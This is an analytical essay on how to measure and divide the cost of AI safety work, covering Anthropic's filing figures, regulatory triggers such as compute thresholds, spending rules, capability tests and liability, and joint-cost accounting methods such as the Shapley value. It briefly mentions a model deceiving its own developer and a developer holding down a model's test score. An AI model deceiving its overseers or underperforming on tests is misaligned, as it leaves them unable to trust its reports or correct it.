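Anthropic's filing for its share sale shows how large the shared computing bill has become. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that figure for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Sacra puts the expense at $9.863 billion for the third quarter alone. Sacra adds that the expense covers more than serving customers, so investors cannot use it to calculate the profit margin on each sale. Investors also cannot use it to calculate the cost of safety.

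Even if Anthropic published the number of chip-hours its safety teams used, the dollar cost would depend on which chips an accountant assigned to them. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than the same computing under long contracts.

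A safety team's share of spending can change with the accounting method even when its work stays the same, which is a good reason to state the share in compute as well as in money. Suppose a developer has 80 units of compute under long contracts at $1 million each and rents another 20 at short notice for $2 million each, for a total of $120 million. Its safety team uses 10 units, or 10 per cent of the compute. At the average price, those units cost $12 million, also 10 per cent of the total. If the accountant assigns the team long-contract chips, the cost is $10 million, or 8.3 per cent. If the accountant assigns it the chips rented at short notice, the cost is $20 million, or 16.7 per cent.

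Long contracts also make the cost of an extra experiment harder to measure. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven infrastructure deals worth $630 billion and finds that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 per cent of them by value. If a safety team stopped using chips that the company had already reserved, the bill would stay the same. When the team uses those chips, the company gives up whatever else they could have done, and ordinary accounts do not record that.

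The filing's measure of "compute efficiency", revenue divided by the cost of compute, could discourage such work. Tully gives a ratio of 2.08 for the second quarter, based on $11.6 billion of revenue and $5.6 billion of compute costs. A safety experiment adds to the cost without adding to that quarter's revenue, so a manager who wanted a better ratio would have a reason to use the chips to serve paying customers instead.

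Some safety measures reduce a company's sales rather than add to its spending, so a budget would not include them. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The sales at risk are comparable in size to the one-third share of Anthropic's 2025 research spending in the table, although not every breach endangers the public and a company wouldn't lose every sale by enforcing its rules.

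A safety budget set in advance can also fall behind the model's capabilities. Rijo quotes a new passage in the filing in which Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Meeting that definition would trigger extra safety rules under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The expense of following those rules would be separate, but a gain in capability would have caused it.

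Outsiders lack some of the commercial figures they would need to check a safety account. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, report that more than 40 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and object that the company does not disclose how much it pays each of them or earns through each. Anthropic had also not yet filed its contracts to buy computing power from them. Without those prices, outsiders cannot reliably estimate how much a given amount of safety compute costs. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales in the United States, can ask for more disclosure, and Strauss and O'Reilly expect Anthropic's filing to set a precedent for other laboratories.

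### Safety as a quantity that firms choose

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy, uses game theory to study how much separate safety spending a market would produce. In the game, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but it may give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which could lead to a fine or damage the agency's reputation.

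The provider moves first and chooses n, the number of data points it will use for safety training. Each agency then bargains with the provider over a fee and chooses k, the number of data points it will add for its own version. Finally, the agencies decide how much to sell. The cost of each unit an agency sells, apart from the fee, is

c = a + b / (k + (n + 1)^ρ)^β.

Here, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b is the extra cost of imperfect training. β sets how quickly more data reduces that extra cost, and ρ discounts the provider's data because that data is less relevant to the agency than its own.

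For example, let a be 0.30, b be 0.20, and both ρ and β be 0.5. With no safety data, each unit costs 0.50. If the provider trains on 9,999 data points, the cost falls to 0.30 + 0.20/10 = 0.32. If the agency then adds 300 data points of its own, the cost falls further, to 0.30 + 0.20/20 = 0.31. The return on safety data shrinks as the firms collect more of it.

Tsoy assumes that the provider pays nothing when the chatbot causes an accident, although an extension in which it is liable gives similar results. The provider still gains from safety because the agencies will pay more for a safer model. But it doesn't capture the full benefit, so it may invest too little. Competition generally pushes the agencies towards more safety than would maximise the industry's profits. Minimum safety standards raise investment in the model, but strict ones reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the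 provider out of the market.

The model assumes that more spending on safety never makes the chatbot less useful. Each firm has already chosen the balance of safety and usefulness that minimises its costs, and extra data only brings the chatbot closer to that balance. The figure a includes any usefulness the firm gave up to reach it. The safety tax is therefore part of a, but the safety budget covers only n and k, so a firm that reported its spending on data would leave the tax out.

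The balance also reflects only the costs that firms bear. Tsoy's model covers only smaller errors and excludes catastrophic risks, so it does not show whether a market would pay for safeguards against an attack on a hospital.

Part of the safety budget can also go to preserving capability. To keep a model useful during safety training, a developer can mix in ordinary examples, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* allows their number to grow in proportion to the safety data. If a developer needs one ordinary example for every safety example, half of the examples it buys are for preserving capability. A strict auditor would refuse to exempt that half, although the developer bought it only because of the safety training.

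## The view that costs should not be divided: regulating the run, the firm or the result

A regulator could avoid disputes over what counts as safety spending by never asking for the figure. One proposal bases a developer's legal duties on the total compute of a training run, another on the company's annual AI spending, and a third on what the model can do or what damage it causes, regardless of what it cost to make. Supporters of all three think a regulator can do its job without knowing how much of the joint cost was for safety.

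A regulator that does not divide costs still needs some other measure to decide what the law covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for the state's governor, suggests comparing triggers by how early the figure can be known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Outside checks matter because companies may ignore a law if they alone decide whether it covers them. According to the report, an earlier AI policy in New York showed this.

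### Counting the whole run

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute does well on all three tests. Developers estimate it before training, since a large run is too expensive to begin without a plan, so a regulator can require strong security from the start. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check the total from the number of chips and the hours they ran, without seeing the model or its data. A single Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^26 would take about 10,000 of these chips a whole year, and a run that large is hard to hide from the chips' owner.

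A developer also can't easily evade a compute threshold by using less compute, because with the same methods it would get a weaker model. It could more easily hold down its model's score on a particular test. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million.

Their remaining reason, that compute tracks risk, is the most disputed. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk, but none of these links is exact. If each link were linear with a correlation of 0.8, and compute affected risk only through this chain, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

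Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" and would use it only as an initial filter. A developer that trained a model above the compute threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would then largely determine which safeguards it needed. Most criticism of compute as a measure of danger does not rule out this modest use of it. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing. A dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious problem, because the filter would not prompt anyone to examine it.

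Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, although the aim is to avoid dividing the run. They point out that fine-tuning a large model usually takes about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, and that other companies may fine-tune the same model many times. Their approach divides the run by stage instead of by purpose, so nobody has to decide whether a training example served safety or capability. It also excludes refusal training without a special exemption.

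The cut between pretraining and later training has become harder to defend as developers have moved more compute into reinforcement learning. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that industry observers put the share of compute used after pretraining at 10 to 20 per cent by 2025, and that many expected it to grow. If a developer uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations for pretraining and 0.3 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning, its model exceeds a threshold of 10^26 only if the regulator counts both. Counting both is now the better rule, even though the total then includes some safety training.

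Compute used after training is a bigger gap. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, gave better answers when it had more time to work on a question. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics and probably took well under 10^26 operations to train. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the legal thresholds don't cover compute used after training. It also lists ways to build a highly capable model that stays under the thresholds, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of an existing one.

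Outside checking is also still mostly hypothetical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the European, American and British approaches and finds that all three rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to confirm a compute total or detect an undisclosed run.

A fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, which would cut the $70 million bill to about $9 million in a little over six years. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, describes the option of a moving threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest one. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, a record-setting model falls below that threshold after about 1.7 years (log 10 / log 4).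 Defenders may have caught up by then, but the model will have the same dangerous skills it had at release.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, though they offer the figure only as an illustration. To apply this test, the regulator needs the company's accounts and budget, and it can know that a company is covered before any particular model exists.

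Supporters of regulating firms by their total yearly spending argue mainly that counting the compute of one model requires too many rulings. Someone has to decide whether to include the computing that produced artificial training data, whether to count a stretch of training twice if the run crashed and had to restart, and how to treat a new technique that failed or a new design that an earlier model discovered. All of these cost money, so a yearly total includes them, and no one has to decide which model they belong to. Under a yearly total, the company also gains little from moving work between projects or from calling a fine-tuned model an old one.

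One of their examples, a model that keeps learning while customers use it, remains a problem under a spending rule because the company could record the same computing as research or as the cost of serving customers. Serving customers costs a large developer billions of dollars a year, so a lot of spending could be classified either way.

Once a law covers the company, the regulator can deal with dangers that don't come from any one model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method or to notice an employee sabotaging its security systems. It might also own a powerful agent with no knowledge of how to make biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge. Each might pose little danger alone, but somebody could use them together. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they find, so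 that no duty depends on what counts as a "new" model.

They compare this to banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A regulator could go further and supervise the company continuously. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* cites a proposal for supervisors who could delay, change or undo a model's release.

The California report raises two concerns about triggers based on the developer. They could cover big companies in other industries that are only trying out AI, and they could miss small companies, such as DeepSeek, that build influential models. The Institute for Law & AI agreed that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, are preferable for now.

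The objection about big companies applies mainly to general measures such as revenue or number of employees. A carmaker with 100,000 workers and a small AI team would spend far less than $1 billion on AI research. But measuring only AI research still requires dividing costs, this time within the company's budget. Suppose the carmaker spends $1.2 billion on software that drives its cars, and $300 million of that goes to a model that can also answer questions and write code. The sample wording covers work aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, so the carmaker could argue that only the $300 million counts.

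A similar argument could arise over safety research, since it isn't clear that studying a finished model counts as an activity "intended to develop or train" one. The rule would still cover the largest developers either way. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent about $7.0 billion in 2025 on everything except serving customers, and removing a third of that for safety would leave $4.7 billion. The spending rule therefore avoids dividing joint costs for companies far above the threshold, which are the ones Ball and Ramakrishnan most want to reach.

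Low-spending developers are a harder problem, because their accounts give a regulator no reason to look at them. Companies that build on one another's models are a related problem. a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* points out that several parties increasingly train a model in turn, so none bears the whole cost. The venture capital firm has an interest in sparing start-ups from regulation, but its description of the industry is accurate. If one company spends $900 million developing a model and publishes the weights, and another spends $200 million improving it, the improved model has cost $1.1 billion, but neither company has passed $1 billion.

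Ball and Ramakrishnan have a good answer to deliberate evasion. Courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and there are so few frontier developers that a sham subsidiary would be easy to spot. This answer doesn't help when the two companies are truly independent. A compute rule could at least add the compute used to train the published model to the second company's total.

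### Regulating what the model can do

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects that policymakers have defined the frontier by inputs such as money and compute because they are easy to measure, when they should have looked at what AI systems do in real operations. The alternative is to attach duties to results. A model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon would then need strong safeguards whether it cost $1 billion or $1 million.

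Many developers already promise something like this. METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025, and nine of the policies included capability thresholds. Under OpenAI's policy, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. OpenAI therefore has to test for critical abilities while it is still training the model.

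The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, prefers capability thresholds to relying on compute. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes compute as "at best" an initial filter, since a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless. Limiting risk directly would be better in principle, but nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. The Forum calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" between compute thresholds and direct risk limits, while admitting that they can miss how people will use a system after release. However, it is discussing policies that companies set for themselves and can rewrite.

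Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level and adequate protections weren't ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company released a substantially changed version in February 2026. ARI, a group that campaigns for federal AI rules, says each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. A capability threshold in law would be harder to abandon, but someone outside the company would have to be able to test whether a model had reached it.

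The California report makes a useful comparison with children's products. American law limits lead to 100 parts per million in any part a child can reach, and a laboratory can measure the amount. This is a performance standard, since the manufacturer may use any process and spend any amount as long as the product passes. Aviation regulators similarly set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

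A standard of this kind for AI would take a lot of testing. Suppose the rule is that a model may help with a certain kind of attack no more than once in 10,000 attempts. If testers make n independent attempts and never succeed, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. They would need about 30,000 failed attempts to show that the model meets the standard. Even then, the result would apply only to attempts like theirs, and a real attacker may think of something else, which isn't a concern when testing for lead.

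Outside testers are far from being able to do this routinely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that they rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days. They usually see only its answers, and some developers limit how many questions they can send. The model could also behave worse than anything they find, so although a failed test can show that a model is dangerous, a passed test is much weaker evidence that it's safe.

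Capability triggers also discourage testing, because a company that finds fewer dangerous skills may face fewer legal duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection to using dangerous properties to decide which companies a law covers. The objection is strong because test results are among the most valuable safety outputs of a training run. The remedy is to base the testing requirement on something else, such as compute or spending, and use the results only to decide what the developer must do next, as Heim and Koessler's filter does.

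### Safety outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the assumption behind capability tests, which is that testers can learn something important about safety from the model itself. They make their case in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a work deadline, and the harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model is never shown. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences have to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

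*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that traditional safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, while people working on frontier AI tend to assess a model apart from any specific use.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, dividing the cost of training could never give the cost of safety, because much of that cost is paid by organizations other than the developer. A hospital that buys a better email scanner is paying for protection against misuse of the model, but the expense does not appear in the developer's accounts.

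Their argument has limits. It is mainly about misuse, and they accept that a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children whatever the context. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that people should choose case by case. The phishing example also depends on the model seeing only the email. An AI agent that writes the message, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has evidence of the whole crime, and its developer could train it to stop. When a model deceives its own developer, the problem is also in the model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that users have little chance of detecting the deception.

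### Liability for the harm

Liability depends even less on the cost of training. If a model contributes to an attack, the victims can sue, and a court will consider what happened, what caused it and whether the developer took reasonable care. Heim and Koessler say that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, should not depend on compute thresholds.

A court may still consider cost when judging whether a developer was careless, by comparing the cost of a missing precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. The precaution's cost is incremental, so the court doesn't need to know what share of the training run was for safety.

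It is hard to decide who should pay for harm when a criminal, a company running the model and its original developer all contributed to it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody yet has a good understanding of how to divide responsibility for misuse. They suggest starting by requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor for misuse and report it, since a pattern of abuse is easier to see across hundreds of requests than in one. Some lawmakers might prefer to protect developers who follow approved practices from lawsuits. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, the Institute for Law & AI's response to a draft of the California report, calls such protection "a risky bet" while the size of the risk is uncertain and nobody has found reliable safeguards.

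### A cheap and dangerous model

A hypothetical case shows where the proposals differ. A company with 20 employees downloads a free model with 30 billion parameters, which another developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The company trains it further on 100 billion tokens of computer code and records of past break-ins. The new model is mediocre at most tasks but very good at breaking into hospital networks. The whole project costs $3 million.

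By the usual rule of thumb, the extra training takes 6 × 30 billion × 100 billion = 1.8 × 10^22 operations, and the original training took 2.7 × 10^24. Even if the regulator adds the two, the total is about a thirty-seventh of 10^26. The $3 million is 0.3 per cent of the $1 billion spending trigger.

| What triggers the duty | What the regulator or court must observe | Earliest time | Result for this model |
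|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Number of chips and hours of use | Before training | Not covered |
| Yearly AI spending | Accounts and budget | Before the year's work begins | Not covered |
| Capability threshold | Tests for particular dangerous skills | During training | Covered, if somebody tests it |
| Performance standard | Many realistic attempts at misuse | Once there is a version ready to test | Fails, if somebody tests it |
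| Liability | The harm, its cause and the developer's care | After the harm | Covered, but the company can't pay for much |

Dividing the cost differently would not bring the project above either threshold, because it is far below both even with every dollar and every operation counted as capability. Lowering the thresholds enough to include the extra training would be unreasonable, because 10^22 operations cost about $7,000 at Heim and Koessler's rate, and thousands of university projects would also be covered.

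A capability threshold fits the danger much better, but the regulator first has to know that the model exists. The definition of capability also matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI by performance on a broad set of general tests, which would leave out a specialised model like this one. To fix this, it suggests several separate triggers, including some for specific kinds of risk. A regulator could, for example, require a test from anyone who trains a model on a large collection of break-in records, whatever the amount of compute. This would be worth doing, but a careless or dishonest company might not disclose its data.

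If the company publishes the weights, outsiders can test the model as much as they like, but no one can recall it. If intruders then use the model to cause $1 billion of damage and the company has only $10 million, the victims can recover at most 1 per cent of their losses from the company, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. A separate law for companies in one risky field might work while there are few such companies. If dangerous models spread widely, limits on owning them would threaten personal liberty and might fail without cooperation between countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan most firmly support heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier models. This could protect a hospital even from a model whose developer was unknown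 to regulators, but the hospital or the public would pay for it, and a trigger based on the developer's costs would not count that spending.

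## Whether a joint cost has a correct division

A separate safety budget makes sense only if safety has a cost of its own, whatever else the training run produces. Economists have a test for this. Let C(k, s) be the lowest cost at which a developer can make a model with capability k and safety s, at given prices for chips, data and staff. A zero for k or s means that the developer sets no target for it. The two outputs have separate costs only if

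C(k, s) = A(k) + B(s),

where A(k) is the cost of meeting the capability target alone and B(s) is the cost of meeting the safety target alone. If the equation holds, the safety target adds B(s) to the bill however capable the model is, and an accountant can record the two costs without dividing anything.

The test comes from *The specification of technology with several kinds of output* (Hall, 1973), which calls a production process "nonjoint" if its cost is a sum of this kind. *Nonjointness and Scope Economies in the Multiproduct Symmetric Generalized McFadden Cost Function* (Stewart, 2007) explains that Hall used "separability" for a different property, which a firm's outputs have if economists can treat them as one combined output.

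### Economies of scope and rivalry

Suppose, for illustration, that a capable model with no safety target costs $100 million, a weak model that meets the safety target costs $30 million, and a capable model that meets the safety target costs $106 million. Two separate projects would cost $130 million, so the developer saves $24 million by making one model, and the separate costs do not add up to the joint cost.

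Economists call such a saving an economy of scope. William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig defined the idea in terms of cost functions in 1982. The standard measure is the sum of the separate costs divided by the cost of producing everything together, which here is 130/106, or about 1.23. If the ratio were below 1, two separate projects would cost the developer less.

Knowledge is a common source of these savings, because a firm can use it for one product without having less for another. Ding (2023) used American census data to test the usual assumption that firms' costs are nonjoint, and rejected it. The savings were concentrated in knowledge-intensive industries such as electronics, aerospace and medical equipment. Ding did not study AI laboratories, but what a model learns in pretraining is a shared input of this kind. A model can use its knowledge of chemistry both to answer a student's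 question and to recognise a request for a poison.

Making more of one output may also change the cost of the other, which is called a cross-effect. If the effect is negative, a more capable model is cheaper to make safe. If it is positive, the same safety target costs more on a more capable model. *Allocatable Fixed Factors and Jointness in Agricultural Production* (Shumway, Pope and Nash, 1981) shows that farms have both kinds. Legumes leave nitrogen in the soil, which makes the next year's corn cheaper to grow. But a farmer with a fixed amount of land can plant more of one crop only by planting less of another, even if the crops have no effect on each other. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips is in the same position until it can get more, so its safety and capability teams may compete for them even if their methods don't conflict.

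Someone who knows only the three total costs, and therefore the $24 million saving, cannot tell whether capability makes safety cheaper or more expensive. Suppose any model, weak or capable, needs a facility that costs $20 million. Excluding the facility, the three costs are $80 million, $10 million and $86 million. Meeting the safety target then costs $10 million on a weak model and $6 million on a capable one, so capability makes safety cheaper. If the facility costs $28 million instead, the remaining costs are $72 million, $2 million and $78 million. The safety target now costs $2 million on a weak model and $6 million on a capable one, so capability makes safety more expensive and the outputs are rivals. The total saving is $24 million in both cases.

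### Thomas's objection to dividing a joint cost

When the equation fails, an accountant who wants a figure for safety's share of the cost has to choose an allocation method. The accounting theorist Arthur Thomas argued in two studies published in 1969 and 1974 that no method is correct. He called an allocation arbitrary when several methods are available and there is no conclusive reason to prefer one. He also called allocations "incorrigible", meaning that no fact could confirm or refute them.

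Callen (1977), in *Financial Cost Allocations*, illustrates the problem with depreciation, the practice of spreading an asset's cost over the years in which a firm uses it. In the example, two projects work better together than apart. Second-year depreciation would be $367 for project A alone and $215 for project B alone, but it is $561 for the pair, $21 less than the sum. A's share is $346 ($561 − $215) if the accountant treats A as an addition to B, but $367 if the accountant treats B as an addition to A. The firm started both projects at once, so the accountant has no factual basis for putting one first.

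The same thing happens with the AI model. One accountant charges $6 million to safety and another charges $18 million. They have the same invoices, computing logs and finished model, and no further audit would settle their disagreement. Thomas used the term "range of ambiguity" for how much a share can vary with the method. In this example, four well-known methods give safety shares ranging from zero to $30 million.

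Thomas was right about the share, but his argument does not apply to the three costs used to calculate it. For example, a developer could in principle test whether a capable model with no safety target costs $100 million by training one.

Firms still divide joint costs anyway. In a chapter of *Cost Allocation* (Young 1985), Gary Biddle and Richard Steinberg describe a 1981 survey of 123 large firms. More than 80 per cent divided the cost of head office and service departments among their divisions, most often to remind managers that these costs exist and that profits must cover them. A rough division is good enough for that purpose but less suitable for judging performance, since a 1968 study found that changing the method could change which of a firm's divisions looked most profitable. Grinyer and Kouhy, in *Matching and incorrigibility*, still describe the problem as unresolved and propose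 gradual changes to accounting practice instead of abandoning allocation.

### Upper and lower limits

Even if no division is uniquely correct, some are clearly unreasonable. Young gives two tests for finding them. Under the stand-alone cost test, no output should bear more than it would cost to produce alone, so safety should bear at most $30 million and capability at most $100 million. Under the incremental cost test, no output should bear less than it adds to the cost of the others, so safety should bear at least $106 million − $100 million = $6 million, and capability at least $106 million − $30 million = $76 million. If the shares add up to $106 million, a division that passes one test also passes the other.

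To understand the limits, suppose a company pays for the capability and a public fund pays for the safety. The fund would not pay more than $30 million, because it could commission its own weak, safe model for that price. If it paid less than $6 million, the company would be subsidising it.

The by-product rule fails both tests in this example. If safety has no net realisable value to deduct, the rule charges all $106 million to capability, which is $6 million more than a capable model would cost alone. Charging nothing to safety passes the tests only when the safety target adds nothing to the cost of the run. An accountant might still accept the error because it is less than 6 per cent of the total, but that reason holds only while the safety target adds little to the cost.

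The tests leave a wide range, since a safety share of $30 million is five times one of $6 million.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of choosing a single figure in 1953. Imagine adding the outputs one at a time and charging each for the cost it adds. If safety comes first, it costs $30 million, and capability then adds $76 million. If capability comes first, it costs $100 million, and safety adds $6 million. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

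safety: (30 + 6)/2 = $18 million

capability: (100 + 76)/2 = $88 million

The shares add up to $106 million. With two outputs, the method splits the $24 million saving equally, so each output's share is its stand-alone cost minus $12 million.

The case for the Shapley value is that, as Shapley proved, it is the only method that meets four conditions. The shares must cover the whole cost. Outputs that affect costs in the same way must bear the same share, and an output that never adds to the cost must bear nothing. Finally, dividing two bills separately and adding the results must give the same answer as dividing the combined bill. The economist Martin Shubik suggested in 1962 that firms could adopt these conditions as accounting conventions, as he recalls in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs* (1984).

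The condition about separate bills matters in practice because without it a firm could change the answer by rearranging its invoices. Suppose an accountant divides costs in proportion to stand-alone cost. Safety's share is then 30/130 of $106 million, or about $24.5 million, which is within the limits. If the firm instead divides its computing bill and its data bill separately, safety's two shares may add up to a different amount.

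| Bill ($ million) | Capability alone | Safety alone | Both | Safety's proportional share | Safety's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 90 | 10 | 92 | 9.2 | 6 |
| Data | 10 | 20 | 14 | 9.3 | 12 |
| Sum of the two shares | | | | 18.5 | 18 |
| Combined bill | 100 | 30 | 106 | 24.5 | 18 |

Under the proportional method, the firm has cut safety's share by $6 million without changing the model or any payment. The Shapley share is $18 million either way. A regulator who had to write a division into law would have a good reason to prefer the Shapley method.

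Callen argues that the conditions answer Thomas's objection, since a method is no longer arbitrary if it is the only one that satisfies reasonable criteria. This is only a partial answer, because the conditions narrow the choice to one method but no observation can show that they are the right conditions. Someone could reasonably object to splitting the saving equally when capability alone costs more than three times as much as safety alone. Callen's conclusion also depends on the accounting profession agreeing to the conditions, which makes the result a defensible convention rather than a discovered fact.

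The Shapley value can also break the stand-alone limit when there are more than two parties. Young applies several methods to a shared water system for 18 Swedish municipalities, which engineers had combined into six groups. Three of the groups, H, K and L, could have built their own system for 27.26 million crowns. Their Shapley shares come to 10.71 + 6.61 + 10.37 = 27.69 million, so they would have been better off building their own. Under the nucleolus, which chooses shares to make the worst-treated group as well off as possible, the three would pay 25.67 million. But under this method, K's share would fall by 0.49 million if the cost of the whole system rose by 4 million. Young proves that with five or more parties, no method can both stay within the stand-alone limits whenever possible and never lower a party's share when costs involving that party rise. He concludes that there is "no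 all-embracing solution" and that the choice of method depends on the purpose.

### The decisions each figure can guide

| Method | Safety's share | Capability's share | Decision it can guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product rule | $0 | $106 million | None about safety; it saves bookkeeping when the amount is too small to matter |
| Incremental cost of safety | $6 million | $100 million | Whether to add the safety target to a capable model |
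| Shapley value | $18 million | $88 million | How two payers split a bill, if they accept its conditions |
| Stand-alone cost of safety | $30 million | $76 million | Whether to build a safe, weak model as a separate project |

A developer that has already decided to make a capable model needs the incremental cost to decide whether to add a safety target. That cost, $6 million, is the only one of these figures that equals the change in total spending. A manager who relied on the $18 million Shapley share would drop a target worth $10 million to the company, leaving it $4 million worse off. A manager who relied on the by-product rule, which assigns safety no cost, would add a target worth only $4 million and lose the company $2 million.

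Incremental cost is often higher than the direct cost of the safety work. C(k, s) holds capability fixed, so if refusal examples cost $2 million and make the model worse at programming, restoring its programming skill is part of the incremental cost. If the extra training costs $4 million, the incremental cost is $6 million, of which $4 million is a safety tax expressed in money.

The figure also holds only if the developer plans for safety from the beginning. If it has already trained the capable model without a safety target, it has spent the $100 million, and the relevant cost is that of fixing the finished model. This could be well above $6 million, because the developer can no longer change the pretraining data cheaply. If the law forbids releasing the model without meeting the target, the developer has to decide whether the whole project is worth $106 million, which it can do without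 dividing the cost.

Incremental cost does not work as a general rule for sharing bills, because charging each output only what it adds would recover 6 + 76 = $82 million and leave $24 million unpaid. A laboratory that wanted its safety and product teams to pay for the whole run would need another method, and the Shapley value is a reasonable choice. The teams might still misstate what they need in order to lower their bills. In another chapter of Young, Theodore Groves proves that if management doesn't know each division's true demand for a shared service, no method of charging the divisions for its full cost can both get honest reports and provide the right amount of the service.

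None of these figures measures harm. C(k, s) would be the same whether meeting the safety target prevented $1 million or $5 billion of expected harm to outsiders, so society has to compare the $6 million with a separate estimate of the harm avoided.

### Measuring the costs of a real laboratory

To estimate C(k, s) for an AI developer, a researcher would first have to define safety. If safety means refusing 99 per cent of a fixed list of dangerous requests, a weak model may need a lot of training to meet the target. If it means keeping expected harm below a certain level, a weak model may meet the target with no safety work, because it can't do much damage. The cross-effect could then be negative under the first definition and positive under the second. Replacing percentages with letter grades wouldn't change the sign, since it would only relabel the same results.

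The researcher would then need costs for models that mostly don't exist. A developer that releases a capable model with safety training knows what that model cost ($106 million in the example), but has no commercial reason to train a second version without the safety target, or a weak version with it. It could train small versions of all three and extrapolate, but the cross-effect might change with scale.

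Small errors matter a great deal here because incremental cost is the difference between two large numbers. If the $106 million and the $100 million each have an independent error of 3 per cent, the error in the difference is

√(3.18² + 3²) ≈ $4.4 million,

so the estimate of $6 million could easily be $2 million or $10 million. Itemised records would help, since a developer can measure the price of a batch of examples much more precisely than the difference between two whole runs. But those records would omit any effect on capability, which the researcher would have to test for separately.

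C(k, s) is also the lowest possible cost, whereas the accounts show what the developer spent, including on failed runs and bad decisions. Bogetoft, Hougaard and Smilgins (2016) point out that a division based on the cost function can't account for the difference between efficient and actual cost without further assumptions about how firms behave. If an engineer's mistake wastes $10 million of computing, someone still has to decide whether to charge part of that loss to safety.

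With data on enough models, a researcher could fit a formula to the costs and test whether safety and capability interact, but the choice of formula can settle the answer in advance. Stewart examined a cost formula that economists often use for firms with several products and found that some common simplifications, such as assuming that doubling all outputs doubles the cost, rule out separate costs. Researchers can also find no interaction just because they assumed that every product uses similar technology, which would be a poor assumption for programming skill and honesty.

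The number of cost figures needed roughly doubles with each added output. A laboratory that counted capability, honesty, resistance to misuse and test results as four outputs would need the cost of every combination, or 2⁴ − 1 = 15 figures. The 18 Swedish municipalities would have required 262,143 figures, which is why the engineers combined the municipalities into groups. A developer deciding on only one safety measure needs just two figures, the cost with that measure and the cost without it, both at the level of capability it plans to sell.

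## What dividing joint costs did in dams, natural gas and nuclear power

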